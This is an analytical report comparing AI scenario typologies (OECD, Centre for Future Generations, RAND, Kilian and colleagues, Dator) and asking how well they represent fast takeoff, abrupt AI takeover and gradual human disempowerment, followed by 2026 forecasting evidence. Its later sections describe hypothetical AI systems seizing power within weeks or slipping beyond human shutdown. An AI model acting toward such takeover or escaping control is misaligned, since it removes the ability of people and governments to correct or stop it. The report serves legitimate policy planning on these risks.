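The open-weight rule is worded inconsistently. In the explanation, the team leaves out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more for policy. The formula beside it excludes futures that combine open-weight models with *insufficient* guardrails, where misuse is most likely. Either version removes one of four possible pairs of answers, so the count is 210 both ways, but the remaining futures differ. The published stories fit the explanation better, since one is about criminals misusing an open-weight model.

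Another difficulty is that the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, so neither answer determines whether anyone misuses a model they have downloaded.

### From 210 combinations to five stories

Some of the 210 surviving combinations are still very strange. In 84 of them, AI can speed up AI research threefold but can't reliably do five-step tasks from an ordinary job, which looks close to contradictory. Another 48 combine an arms race with an agreement that restricts the most powerful models. This also sounds contradictory, but it could happen because governments sometimes sign treaties and then cheat.

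After applying the rules, the team used judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten clusters, an average of 21 combinations each if none were dropped. It gave a variation in one answer its own scenario only if it judged that the variation would change what a policymaker should do.

Their worked example is rivalry between the United States and China. The typical story has automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no international agreement. Even with these conditions and the arms race itself fixed, 12 combinations remain, which differ in whether useful agents exist, whether anyone has solved alignment, and what happens with open-weight models and guardrails. The team asked whether differences like these would meaningfully change the story. The difference in alignment seems likely to, because a government that wins a race to build AI it can't align may gain nothing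 by winning.

The team said it had no fixed number of scenarios in mind but wanted no more than ten, to avoid overwhelming readers. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings | Growth in the largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plateau** | AI hits technical limits | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | 2.5 times a year |
| **Big AI** | A few companies take control of AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | 3 times |
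| **Diplomacy** | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | 3.25 times |
| **Arms Race** | Governments compete for dominance | Hot War; Multipolar World | 3.25 times |
| **Take-off** | AI systems improve themselves rapidly | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | 3.5 times |

The team added assumed growth rates to describe the stories in numbers. These rates fall over time, most steeply in Plateau. The team chose not to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

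Some of the endings came from outside the 512 combinations. The team consulted 20 experts from universities, governments and civil society, deliberately leaving out people with direct industry ties. It had first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers thought countries might instead settle into a long, wary standoff, so the team added a second ending to Arms Race. It also revised one ending of Take-off after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released strong open-weight models.

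Each scenario has one opening that leads to two endings. In Özcan and colleagues' Plateau scenario, progress slows until 2027, when the leading company gambles on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model. In the ending A Bright Winter, the run disappoints, investors flee, and AI becomes a cheap and useful everyday tool. In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a comparable open-weight model with safeguards. A research collective breaks the safeguards, and hackers use the resulting model to attack shops, transport networks and local governments.

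These endings are quite different on the nine parameters, since one has reliable agents and a powerful open-weight model and the other probably has neither. The name Plateau also doesn't fit Decentralised Mayhem well. Grouping the endings makes sense only if a reader wants to know which futures look the same until 2027, as a policymaker reasonably might.

### What happened to speed

One of the candidate parameters was "Discontinuous take-off". The answer was yes if a leading developer went from automating half of its AI research to artificial superintelligence in less than a month. Because this definition sets a time limit, it concerns speed more than discontinuity, as this report used those terms earlier.

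The Centre for Future Generations classed the abruptness of takeoff as upstream, because it "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment", and left it out of the nine parameters. The team also dropped decisive strategic advantage as a downstream effect, because they thought superintelligence would probably lead to one.

Özcan and colleagues brought speed back in a chart that plots the published scenarios by speed of AI progress (vertical axis) and concentration of development (horizontal axis). They admit that these dimensions are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate. They built the scenarios from nine axes and added these two afterwards to help people compare them, but a reader who sees only the chart could easily assume that the set came from only two axes.

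The chart is acceptable as a rough map, but it is less reliable than the parameters behind it. People can check whether a developer is a year ahead, but not whether a scenario belongs slightly higher on an axis with no units. The chart also can't replace the endings, because two endings can have the same speed. The team gives both endings of Take-off identical scores for automated AI research from 2029 onwards, although people lose control in only one of them.

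### Who leads and who gains

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, RAND researchers Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) build their scenarios around geopolitics. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and will transform the world. They sort the scenarios by whether one actor or several lead its development, and by how AGI affects the balance of power.

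| | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Empowers the United States** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| **Empowers its adversaries** | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| **Weakens both** | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| **Development halts** | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The team drafted scenarios from existing literature and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They wanted to cover the most consequential futures, including unlikely ones. The second axis has four values because the interviewees disliked a simple choice between the United States winning and losing. The team considered a fifth value, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on everyone else, but merged it into the first two because such gains usually favour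 one side.

All eight combinations have a scenario, including Authoritarian Advantage, in which China dominates AGI. The Centre for Future Generations' front-runner rule would exclude that scenario unless China was less than a year ahead or an international agreement was in force.

The Corked Bottle also shows the risk of discarding combinations that merely sound contradictory. In this scenario, a large AI accident frightens governments into a treaty that limits AGI and allows inspectors into data centres. The United States and China both sign it but secretly keep developing AGI, so an arms race and a safety agreement coexist, as in those 48 combinations.

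The Corked Bottle, though, is hard to place by the team's own definition. The last row is for futures in which AGI development stops before it can affect geopolitics, but in this scenario development only slows, and the two countries watch each other for cheating and consider breaking the treaty. Elsewhere the team describes the category as "halted or significantly delayed", which fits better.

Pavel and colleagues consider the number of leading actors a crucial influence on who gains, and their reasons are sensible. For instance, expensive computing power favours a few rich countries, while an unexpected cheap method would favour everybody else. But the table can't demonstrate this influence, because it pairs every outcome with both one leader and several. If the number of leaders determined the outcome, some cells would be empty. The team acknowledges that the axes are "not fully independent"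 and that political decisions also affect how centralised development becomes.

An axis of outcomes has the same weakness as the tree of five worlds. A government can find out how many actors are close to AGI, but not whom AGI will empower.

The stories also differ in assumptions that the axes don't cover. The Wild Frontier, in which many states, companies and other groups have AGI and governments can't keep order, assumes that AGI is cheap to build. Cold War 2 and The Corked Bottle assume it stays expensive, so only a few actors can afford it. All three are in the column for several actors, so a change in cost would affect several cells at once. The happiest scenario in that column also assumes that developers can make AGI do what people want. The team lists the main assumptions under each story, so a reader who doubts one of them can see which futures depend on it, and more scenario writers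 should do this.

### Fifteen million combinations

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 axes, by far the most of any of these sets. Six concern the technology, including capability, takeoff speed, how widely AI spreads and when it arrives. Three concern competition and the main dangers. The other five cover who develops AI, where, and how well people control it.

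The paper has 14 axes, four with four values and ten with three. These give 4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544 combinations, which would take almost 29 years to read at one minute each. The paper gives the total number of values as 47, but its multiplication and table of results use 46.

*Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a call for participants, asks people to rate single elements of scenarios, such as "fast takeoff" or "arms race", for likelihood and impact. The team received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. A computer averaged the ratings of two elements at a time and sorted the pairs into four groups with similar scores. The team then turned these groups into stories.

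| Scenario | Takeoff | Who has advanced AI | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balancing Act** | Slow | Many people, after individuals find a new approach | After about 2062 |
| **Accelerating Change** | Moderate, with open competition | Several large companies, mainly Western | 2042 to 2062 |
| **Shadow Intelligent Networks** | Unexpected, spread across a network | Many communicating AI agents | 2042 to 2062 |
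| **Emergence** | Fast | One company or secret government programme in Asia | Before 2042 |

The respondents gave fast takeoff the highest impact of any element, 88 out of 100, and a likelihood of 45 per cent. They rated each element separately, and the likelihoods for the four kinds of takeoff (33, 55, 55 and 45 per cent) add up to 188. If exactly one of the four will happen, scaling the likelihoods to add up to 100 gives fast takeoff about 24 per cent. This figure is rough because the team asked people to place each item on a scale, not to divide a probability among the four.

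Averaging makes the numbers harder still to interpret. In the paper's example, AGI has a likelihood of 51 per cent and a competitive takeoff 55 per cent, so the pair gets 53. But the chance of both happening can't exceed the chance of either one, so it is at most 51 per cent and could be far lower. Morphological analysis is supposed to detect pairs that are unlikely to occur together, and an average can't show this. For example, slow takeoff and an arrival within 20 years would get a middling score even if nobody thought they could coincide.

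Kilian and colleagues also report 1,120 pairs after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 values on these 14 axes allow only 981 distinct pairs. They may have included a fifteenth axis without counting it, since a later part of the analysis mentions several kinds of superintelligence that are missing from the table of results.

The grouping raises a more serious problem. The computer grouped elements that people had scored similarly, whether or not they belonged in the same story. Emergence takes place in Asia because the respondents rated development in Asia much as they rated a fast takeoff, as fairly dangerous and moderately likely. They rated development in the United States or Europe as very likely (78 per cent) and low in impact (20 out of 100). A fast takeoff in California therefore fits none of the four groups well, although nobody had argued that it couldn't happen, and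 most people who worry about a fast takeoff would probably expect it there.

The team noticed something similar in the Accelerating Change scenario, where AI advances because it gains a real or simulated body, and governance is quite good despite geopolitical tension. The team calls some of these conditions less intuitive but welcomes the unusual combinations. The survey was meant to find new scenarios, and people who write scenarios by hand tend to repeat the combinations they know. But an unusual combination is useful only if someone can explain how its parts fit together.

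The team also chose the number of groups, because the sorting method divides the pairs into as many as its user requests. The team considered two to ten and settled on four. Its set is the same size as the OECD's, despite having 14 axes and 15 million combinations.

Kilian and colleagues also found that ratings for fast takeoff, centralised AI, an arms race and weak governance tended to rise and fall together, while slower takeoffs went with widely shared AI. This resembles the dependence between speed and a single winner described earlier, but it is evidence about how people in 2022 connected these ideas. If many respondents had read the same books, their ratings would agree even if the books were wrong.

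### Which axes recur

All four sets have some version of an axis for who has advanced AI, and the crisis-planning axes in the previous section include one too. This axis is popular because governments can influence who has advanced AI, for example through export controls on chips, and are directly affected by it. Axes for international rivalry and rules are almost as common.

Takeoff speed is a much rarer axis. Only Kilian and colleagues used it to build their scenarios, and only they included a range of arrival dates for advanced AI as another. The ministry could therefore use most sets to answer its question about a clear lead, but hardly any to answer its question about whether takeoff lasts less than a year. Perhaps teams that write for policymakers prefer variables that policy can change directly, whereas laws could only make a slow takeoff more likely.

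Cooperation among AI agents appears only once in these sets, as a value on Kilian and colleagues' capability axis. They called it an "AI ecology" of many specialised systems that interact, and their respondents thought it the most likely of the axis's four values. The scenario built on it, Shadow Intelligent Networks, is the closest in any of the sets to the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Centre for Future Generations considered a parameter for public anger at AI, which required more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens to want AI progress shut down, but dropped it as an upstream factor.

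| Axis | OECD | Centre for Future Generations | Pavel and colleagues | Kilian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has or leads advanced AI** | Yes, as access | Yes, three parameters | Yes | Yes |
| **International rivalry** | Theme in every scenario | Yes | Yes, as who gains | Yes |
| **Rules and agreements** | Yes | Yes | Partly, as a halt | Yes |
| **Technical safety** | Partly | Yes | Assumption in some stories | Yes |
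| **How capable AI is** | No | Yes | No, assumes AGI | Yes |
| **Takeoff speed** | No | Only on the chart | No | Yes |
| **Arrival date** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Discontinuity** | No | Dropped | No | Only as part of speed |
| **Effects on jobs** | Theme in every scenario | Dropped | Discussed where relevant | No |
| **Public backlash** | No | Dropped | No | No |
| **Interaction among AI systems** | No | No | No | Only as a kind of capability |
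| **How alike AI systems are** | No | No | No | No |

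## Can these typologies represent an abrupt takeoff or a loss of control?

Most of those sets of AI scenarios leave out takeoff speed and discontinuity. A sceptic could go further and argue that scenario typologies are the wrong tool for an abrupt takeoff or a loss of control. The argument has four premises:

- The categories describe states of society, such as collapse, and leave out how fast society gets there.
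- One takeoff can belong to several categories, at the same time or one after another.
- Scenario teams discard jumps as implausible before they write any stories.
- Scenario exercises are meant for people who can still act in the future described, and a loss of control takes that ability away.

All four are partly true, and planners can do something about each of them.

### States without speeds

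Dator's transformation could take five months or fifty years, and a government that has prepared for "transformation" may have prepared for only one of these. The simplest fix is to add a speed axis. With three speeds, the four archetypes become 12 combinations, none of them obviously empty. Even discipline can happen quickly, as it did in the spring of 2020, when governments closed schools, offices and borders within weeks.

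The ministry should base the boundaries between takeoff speeds on how quickly it can respond. Suppose it needs four months to notice a takeoff, agree on what to do and do it. It would then be too slow to respond to a takeoff that lasts one month or three, but would have time to act during one that lasts a year. Four months would therefore be a more useful cutoff than its original cutoff of one year.

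The total length of a takeoff can still be misleading. Suppose AI ability doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and so on, which is the earlier hyperbola with b = 1. The whole takeoff lasts 24 months. If the ministry is convinced only once ability has doubled in less than two months, it must wait until the fourth doubling ends at 22.5 months. It then has about six weeks left, although this counts as a two-year takeoff in its typology. For planning, the time left once the evidence is clear matters more than the total, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on what evidence the ministry will accept.

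The premise is right about the archetypes, but it is a weak objection to typologies in general because Kilian and colleagues had already included a speed axis.

### One takeoff, several categories

Dator allows for some overlap between his categories, and takeoffs are among the cases that are hard to classify. In the Flash Economy, people live comfortably for a year before the machines use up what humans need to survive. Which archetype the story fits depends on what one classifies and at what point in the story.

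| What one classifies | First year | After water and oxygen run out |
|---|---|---|
| **World output** | Continued growth | Continued growth |
| **Technology** | Transformation | Transformation |
| **People's standard of living** | Continued growth | Collapse |
| **People's control over the economy** | Collapse begins | Collapse |

An analyst can fix this by stating whose future is being classified, and at what date. The Flash Economy is a collapse for humanity at the end of the story, however much the machines produce. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recommended something similar when they asked for whom a change is a collapse.

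This precision multiplies the number of scenarios, since four archetypes for each of four subjects give 4^4 = 256 combinations at one date and 65,536 at two. A planner therefore has to limit the number of subjects, and "humanity" may be too broad to be one of them. In relative disempowerment, people get richer while they lose influence, so a single label for humanity would hide that loss. Anyone studying loss of control has to classify control separately from welfare.

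A foresight study by the JRC (2024), the European Commission's research service, treated control separately in this way. It identified 40 risks in a range of possible futures. Experts judged the scope and severity of these risks in a Delphi survey, which runs over several rounds so that participants can revise their answers. The study classed three risks as potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans". The experts could judge how bad that loss would be without deciding whether a world run by machines counts as a collapse or a transformation. Their answers concern severity, so they are not evidence that such a loss is likely.

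### How jumps disappear

The most direct evidence that scenario teams leave out jumps is more than twenty years old and does not concern AI. Van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt (2005) compared how 22 scenario studies treated surprises, and found that 11 included discontinuities. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works on scenario use, summarises the results. Seven of the 11 studies were exploratory and four supported a decision. In ten of the 11, the team had worked by intuition rather than by a formal procedure. None of the model-based studies included a surprise.

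Half the studies had a discontinuity, so scenario teams do not always remove them. The difference between intuitive and formal methods is more worrying for AI, because much of the research on takeoff uses growth models. But a model can include a jump if its builders want one, and the MTAIR model has a separate output for discontinuity. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only 22 studies and the researchers had to judge what counted as a discontinuity.

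The count also can't show why the other 11 studies had no discontinuity. Their teams may have considered a jump and rejected it, or never thought of one. A review of American national security suggests that the second explanation is often right. In 1999 the Hart–Rudman Commission, which warned of a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, examined 20 earlier scenario studies. According to the European Environment Agency, all of them tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely considered other possibilities that could produce startling results.

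In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall*, Van Notten (2005) concludes that scenarios can in theory be used to consider discontinuity but often fall short in practice. He recommends a "culture of curiosity" in the organisations that want scenarios, since commissioning a study is not enough. He also warns against treating a run of recent shocks as evidence that shocks have become more frequent. Twenty-five years before he wrote, few Europeans would have predicted the fall of communism, a reunited Germany or a single currency.

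*Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper about environmental scenarios, describes more precisely how jumps get lost. It gives four reasons for what it calls "continuity bias":

- Many scenario writers believe that the world changes gradually, or that surprises average out in the long run.
- Scientists are reluctant to speculate, and they apply standards of proof that suit findings better than stories.
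- Governments help to produce many of the scenarios, and officials from different countries have to agree on them.
- Modellers rely on equations that they have fitted to the past, which cannot reproduce a change in how society works.

The IPCC's emissions scenarios from the early 2000s are the clearest example of deliberate exclusion, because they left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios that already existed in the literature. The need for consensus even ruled out imaginative titles for the scenarios. A critic of a later set complained that its storylines "all run on like clockwork" to the end of the century.

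Consensus can filter out jumps that each participant would probably accept alone. Suppose ten officials each have a veto, and each has an 80 per cent chance of finding a particular jump plausible enough to include. If they judge independently, the jump has only about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of being included.

The paper's four reasons come from its authors' "collective experience" as insiders, not from measurement. The authors also accept their reviewers' point that scenario writers in business and the military may pay more attention to surprises.

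Their claim that continuity is "arguably" the least plausible future is hard to apply to AI, because they define discontinuity as a significant shift in the structure of society and nature. Under that definition, gradual disempowerment would be a discontinuity even if no metric jumped. Jumps in the narrower sense that AI Impacts uses are rare, and Hines and colleagues found only one domain that went straight from baseline to transformation.

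A team may therefore be right that an abrupt takeoff is unlikely, but it would be wrong to remove the scenario for that reason alone. Suppose the ministry gives an abrupt takeover a 2 per cent chance and moderate job losses a 60 per cent chance, and judges the takeover 100 times as harmful. Multiplying chance by harm gives 2 for the takeover and 0.6 for the job losses. A rule that drops every scenario with a chance below 5 per cent would remove the more important one.

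A typology can also leave out jumps for reasons unrelated to plausibility. The Centre for Future Generations dropped its "Discontinuous take-off" parameter because of where the parameter sat in the chain of causes. The Centre also acknowledges that people judge plausibility and relevance differently, and it hoped outside experts would point out plausible scenarios it had missed.

### Jumps between cells

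The two-by-two matrix has another difficulty with jumps. The European Environment Agency reports two criticisms of the matrix, which one writer quoted by Bishop and colleagues called the "gold standard of corporate scenario generation".

Postma and Liebl (2005) argue that the usual axis-based methods systematically exclude surprising or paradoxical developments because such developments look inconsistent or logically impossible. For example, a team using the strictness of regulation and the speed of AI progress as its axes might reject the combination of strict rules and very fast progress. But strict rules could drive the best researchers into one secret government laboratory, where they would make faster progress than they had in competing companies.

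A matrix also gives each scenario one value on each axis. If AI progress is slow until 2031 and then jumps, the scenario starts in one cell and ends in another, so neither cell describes it properly. The ministry could draw the jump as an arrow between the two cells of its table, but it would have to look for such jumps deliberately, because filling in the four cells would never produce one.

The other criticism is that a team may not agree on what its axes mean. According to much of the advice on scenario planning, a team needs a shared understanding of them. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) studied a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and found three contradictory interpretations of the same axes. The project went ahead anyway and produced several publications that treated the axes differently. Members of an AI project could easily interpret "speed" and "control"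 differently too. For example, one member might use "speed" to mean the speed of research and another the speed of economic change.

The published way to avoid excluding surprises is to build scenarios inductively. A team collects trends and possible events, combines them into stories, and only then looks for what the stories have in common, instead of deducing four stories from two driving forces. The team can include wild cards (unlikely events with large effects) and paradoxical elements that a matrix would have ruled out. A claim that two developments are inconsistent often depends on one person's assumptions, and a larger group may find that the claim doesn't hold.

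This is a good answer to the problem of paradoxical futures. However, a team that works inductively can't find missing scenarios by looking for empty cells in a table, and another team could produce quite different stories from the same trends. The ministry could first collect stories without axes and then use a table to check what they leave out.

The Global Scenarios Group, which worked on long-term sustainability in the 1990s, instead made a break with present society part of its categories. As *Global Discontinuity* describes them, Conventional Worlds scenarios keep the basic structure of present society, Barbarization scenarios lead to badly degraded societies and environments, and Great Transitions lead to flourishing forms of civilisation. A smooth but fast takeoff could be a Great Transition if it went well. A world in which machines keep everyone comfortable but powerless is harder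 to place, because it is neither badly degraded nor obviously flourishing.

### Starting with the shock

In a shock scenario, the writers take a jump as given and ask only whether its consequences make sense, so they don't have to argue about whether it is plausible. The ministry could assume that one company makes three years of AI progress in a month, leave everything else as it was the day before, and write down what happens week by week. It would then have to consider, for example, whether the company would tell the government and what its competitors would do when they found out.

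Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* offers some theoretical support for this. The theory, which comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, replaces probability with plausibility and concentrates on extreme outcomes. In it, people judge possible outcomes by how surprised they would be if they happened. The probabilities of rival futures have to add up to 100 per cent, so raising one means lowering another, whereas degrees of surprise have no fixed total. An official can therefore admit that a jump would not astonish her and still believe that gradual progress is the best forecast.

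This makes it easier to include an abrupt jump in a set of scenarios, but it doesn't help much in deciding how to spend a budget. A ministry with only enough money to prepare for two of its six scenarios still needs at least rough probabilities to choose which two.

A team can also avoid the need for consensus by writing more than one ending. Özcan and colleagues gave each of their openings two endings, and a team could make one smooth and the other abrupt. Its members would then have to agree only on the opening. Readers may assume that the two endings are equally likely, so the writers should tell them if they think one is more likely.

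*Imagining sustainability* (Sondeijker, Geurts and colleagues, 2006) describes transition scenarios, which deliberately include combinations of events that are possible but seem "idealistic and improbable from today's perspective". These scenarios are meant to guide a complete change in how a society works, such as in its energy system, so a writer who rejected everything that looks odd today could not describe that change.

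Transition scenarios, however, lead by definition to a desired and sustainable future. The relaxed standard of plausibility therefore applies to pleasant surprises, and the method is unlikely to produce a scenario of machine takeover. A team that kept the relaxed standard but dropped the desirable ending could write a scenario in which a series of individually odd decisions leaves an AI system in charge of a country's power grid.

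### When nobody can act

Dator tells workshop participants to "make the best of the future you find yourself in" and not to dwell on its negative aspects except to understand and respond to them. Nobody could do this after human extinction, but people could in milder cases. Relatively disempowered people could still have homes, friends and hobbies, and they could sensibly ask how to live well without influence, as many people have done under governments they could not change. But they could no longer take back control, which is what a planner would most want them to do.

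Scenarios that involve a loss of control should be used to plan for the period before it happens. Dator's exercise already includes a similar step. After participants explore a future, they discuss how probable and desirable it is, then name five things people should do now to move towards its good aspects and five to prevent its bad ones. Dator usually looks several decades ahead, but a takeoff that might begin soon would require a much shorter horizon.

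A loss-of-control scenario can therefore end at the last moment when someone could still change the outcome, and the ministry can plan backwards from there. Suppose the ministry still needs four months to respond and a takeover would be complete three months after takeoff begins. The last moment to start responding is then a month before takeoff, so the ministry has to act on signs that appear before then and risk a false alarm.

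Gradual disempowerment has no single moment when control is lost, but it becomes harder to reverse each year. A hospital that has just replaced half its doctors with AI can hire doctors again, but thirty years later there may be nobody left who knows how to train them.

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People therefore make two choices, first to invent a technology and then to adopt it. They can reconsider adoption many times during gradual disempowerment, but in an abrupt takeover they may never make the second choice, because the system acts before anyone has decided to use it. Planning for an abrupt takeover therefore has to concentrate on what developers build and test.

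Writers also have practical reasons to produce these scenarios early and to include actions people can take. *Scenario planning to enable foresight in crisis management* (Luesink, Wolbers and colleagues, 2024) addresses how hard foresight becomes once a crisis is under way. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), whom the European Environment Agency cites, found that managers may reject scenarios about threats they have no viable response to. Officials may put aside even an accurate scenario if it offers no way to avoid extinction. Writers can begin the story while real options remain, but they should not invent an easy escape to keep readers' attention.

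It is less clear how much scenario planning would help. The European Environment Agency found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits people often claim for it. The only study it found that measured organisations' performance covered British water companies and IT consultancies. In both industries, the use of scenarios was correlated with higher profits and returns on capital. But profitable companies can more easily afford planners, so higher profits may have led to the use of scenarios.

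A more relevant example is a series of workshops at a Californian water agency. Managers and others with an interest in the agency's work came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their minds about how to respond. This is evidence that scenarios can teach officials about a slow public threat, but it doesn't show that the officials then prevented any harm. An abrupt takeover would also give officials far less time to use what they had learned.

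### Four cases

Four invented cases can test how well the schemes represent speed and control together.

- **Plateau:** AI stops improving much. Many companies sell similar systems, and people use them as tools.
- **Smooth but fast takeoff under human control:** AI goes from human level to far beyond it in eight months, with no jump. One company leads throughout, and people can correct its systems or switch them off.
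- **Abrupt takeover by one system:** one company's AI jumps far ahead of everything else and seizes power within weeks.
- **Gradual disempowerment:** over several decades, people hand work and decisions to AI systems from many companies until they have little influence left, although the economy keeps growing.

The table classifies them by Dator's archetypes, by the chart of speed and concentration that Özcan and colleagues used, and by the axes of the takeover scenarios.

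| Case | Dator's archetypes | Speed and concentration | Takeover classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plateau** | Continued growth | Slow, many developers | No place |
| **Smooth but fast takeoff under human control** | Transformation | Fast, one developer | No place |
| **Abrupt takeover by one system** | Collapse if people die out, otherwise no good fit | Fast, one developer | Sudden jump, one system |
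| **Gradual disempowerment** | Continued growth, until people's loss of influence is obvious | Slow, many developers | No jump, many systems, but only if they are misaligned |

Dator's archetypes easily separate the plateau from the controlled takeoff. But they merge the plateau with most of gradual disempowerment, because in both cases the economy grows and familiar institutions seem to carry on. A workshop using Dator's usual time horizon might not look far enough ahead to see the two differ. The archetypes also put an abrupt takeover that kills everyone in the same category as a meteor strike. If the AI lets people live, the nearest category is transformation, but Dator's definition assumes that people welcome the change.

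The four cases occupy only two positions on the chart, and each position contains one case in which people keep control and one in which they lose it. The cases were chosen to produce this result, with a single leading company in both fast ones and many in both slow ones. If several companies had shared the lead in the controlled takeoff, it would have had a different position from the takeover, but only because of the number of companies. A finer scale would also put gradual disempowerment somewhat higher than the plateau, since AI has to keep improving for people to become unnecessary. A reader could not tell from either difference who is in charge.

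The takeover classification distinguishes the two losses of control well. It doesn't cover the other two cases, which is reasonable because its purpose is to compare takeovers, but it would be a poor choice for a government that also wants to prepare for a plateau. It also fits gradual disempowerment poorly when no system is misaligned.

Gradual disempowerment has no permanent place in any of the schemes if people interrupt it, so its row in the table applies only if nobody manages to stop the process. Jedlička expects gradual paths to branch, reverse or jump as people react. If a revolt in the twentieth year led to strict limits on AI, for example, the same future would end in Dator's discipline category.

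Two of the ministry's initial questions separate all four cases: whether takeoff would last less than a year and whether people could still switch the systems off.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Under a year** | Smooth but fast takeoff | Abrupt takeover |
| **Not under a year** | Plateau | Gradual disempowerment |

So a typology with only two axes can represent both an abrupt takeover and a gradual loss of control, if they are the right axes. This one still merges other futures, since a fast takeoff under human control goes in the same cell whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. Control is also an outcome, which officials can't know in advance.

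The question about switching off AI systems needs more careful wording for gradual disempowerment. Engineers might be able to cut the power to every data centre throughout the process, but if AI has come to grow the food and run the hospitals, no government would dare to give the order. The ministry should ask whether people could switch the systems off and still keep themselves alive. The answer could change from yes to no years before anyone has a reason to switch them off.

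## Which type of scenario does the evidence of 2026 favour?

Nobody can answer the ministry's two questions directly yet, because a takeoff can be timed only once it is over. But the measurements of 2026 are relevant to continuity, speed and feedback. They favour fast and fairly smooth progress, in which AI does a growing share of AI research but does not yet make that progress self-sustaining. They are strong evidence against a plateau, at least up to September. Several of the most important figures come from the companies that build the systems.

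### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and successful forecasters. In 2025 it gave the panel three scenarios for 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Under rapid progress, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Moderate progress lies between the two.

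The average expert expected that, at the end of 2030, 23 per cent of the panel would say the world most resembled the rapid scenario and 28 per cent would choose the slow one (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). That leaves 49 per cent for the moderate scenario.

These numbers are easy to misread as the chances of each scenario happening. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected that the Institute had reported them that way when panelists were only choosing the best match, and the Institute promised a correction. An expected share of votes also does not determine the probability that a majority will choose a scenario. If every expert were certain that exactly 23 per cent would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. If they expected either a bare majority or nobody to choose it, with the same average of 23 per cent, the chance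 would be about 45 per cent.

The three scenarios are also of little use for assessing an abrupt takeoff, because the rapid scenario would cover both a world in which superintelligence arrived in 2028 and one that barely fit the scenario's description.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which gives highlights of the 2026 survey, has no new figures for the three-way split, but other answers moved towards larger effects. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, like electricity, rose from 38 to 53 per cent. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. The survey's demanding definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile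 professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. But the panel already looks too cautious on one question, about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

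The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Reaching that from 3.1 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, which would happen in early 2027 even at the older pace of seven months per doubling. One question about software doesn't discredit the panel, but the gap suggests that the panel's other forecasts may also underestimate the pace of progress.

### How closely reality has followed *AI 2027*

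Kokotajlo and his co-authors have graded their own scenario twice. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the method of averaging. The LessWrong copy gives 58 to 66 per cent averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent over individual predictions.

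A slower pace also lengthens the takeoff. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of the pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, about 18 months instead of 12. The ministry's one-year cutoff would then put the scenario in a different row.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It had dropped some older predictions and changed how it measured others, so part of the rise may come from those changes. The story's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its numerical predictions. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the survey chosen to measure public attention to AI showed no increase. The best Chinese models were predicted to be about six months behind, and the actual gap was about seven. That gap is a narrow American lead by the Centre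 for Future Generations' definition.

The grades are useful because few scenario writers make checkable predictions. But the grades cover only the years before the story's takeoff. The predictions could have earned the same grade in 2026 whether the world was heading for steady progress or for an explosion in 2027.

The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo pushed back his date for artificial general intelligence to about 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an "Automated Coder" (an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers) moved up from late 2029 to mid-2028.

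### Smooth on one measure, abrupt on another

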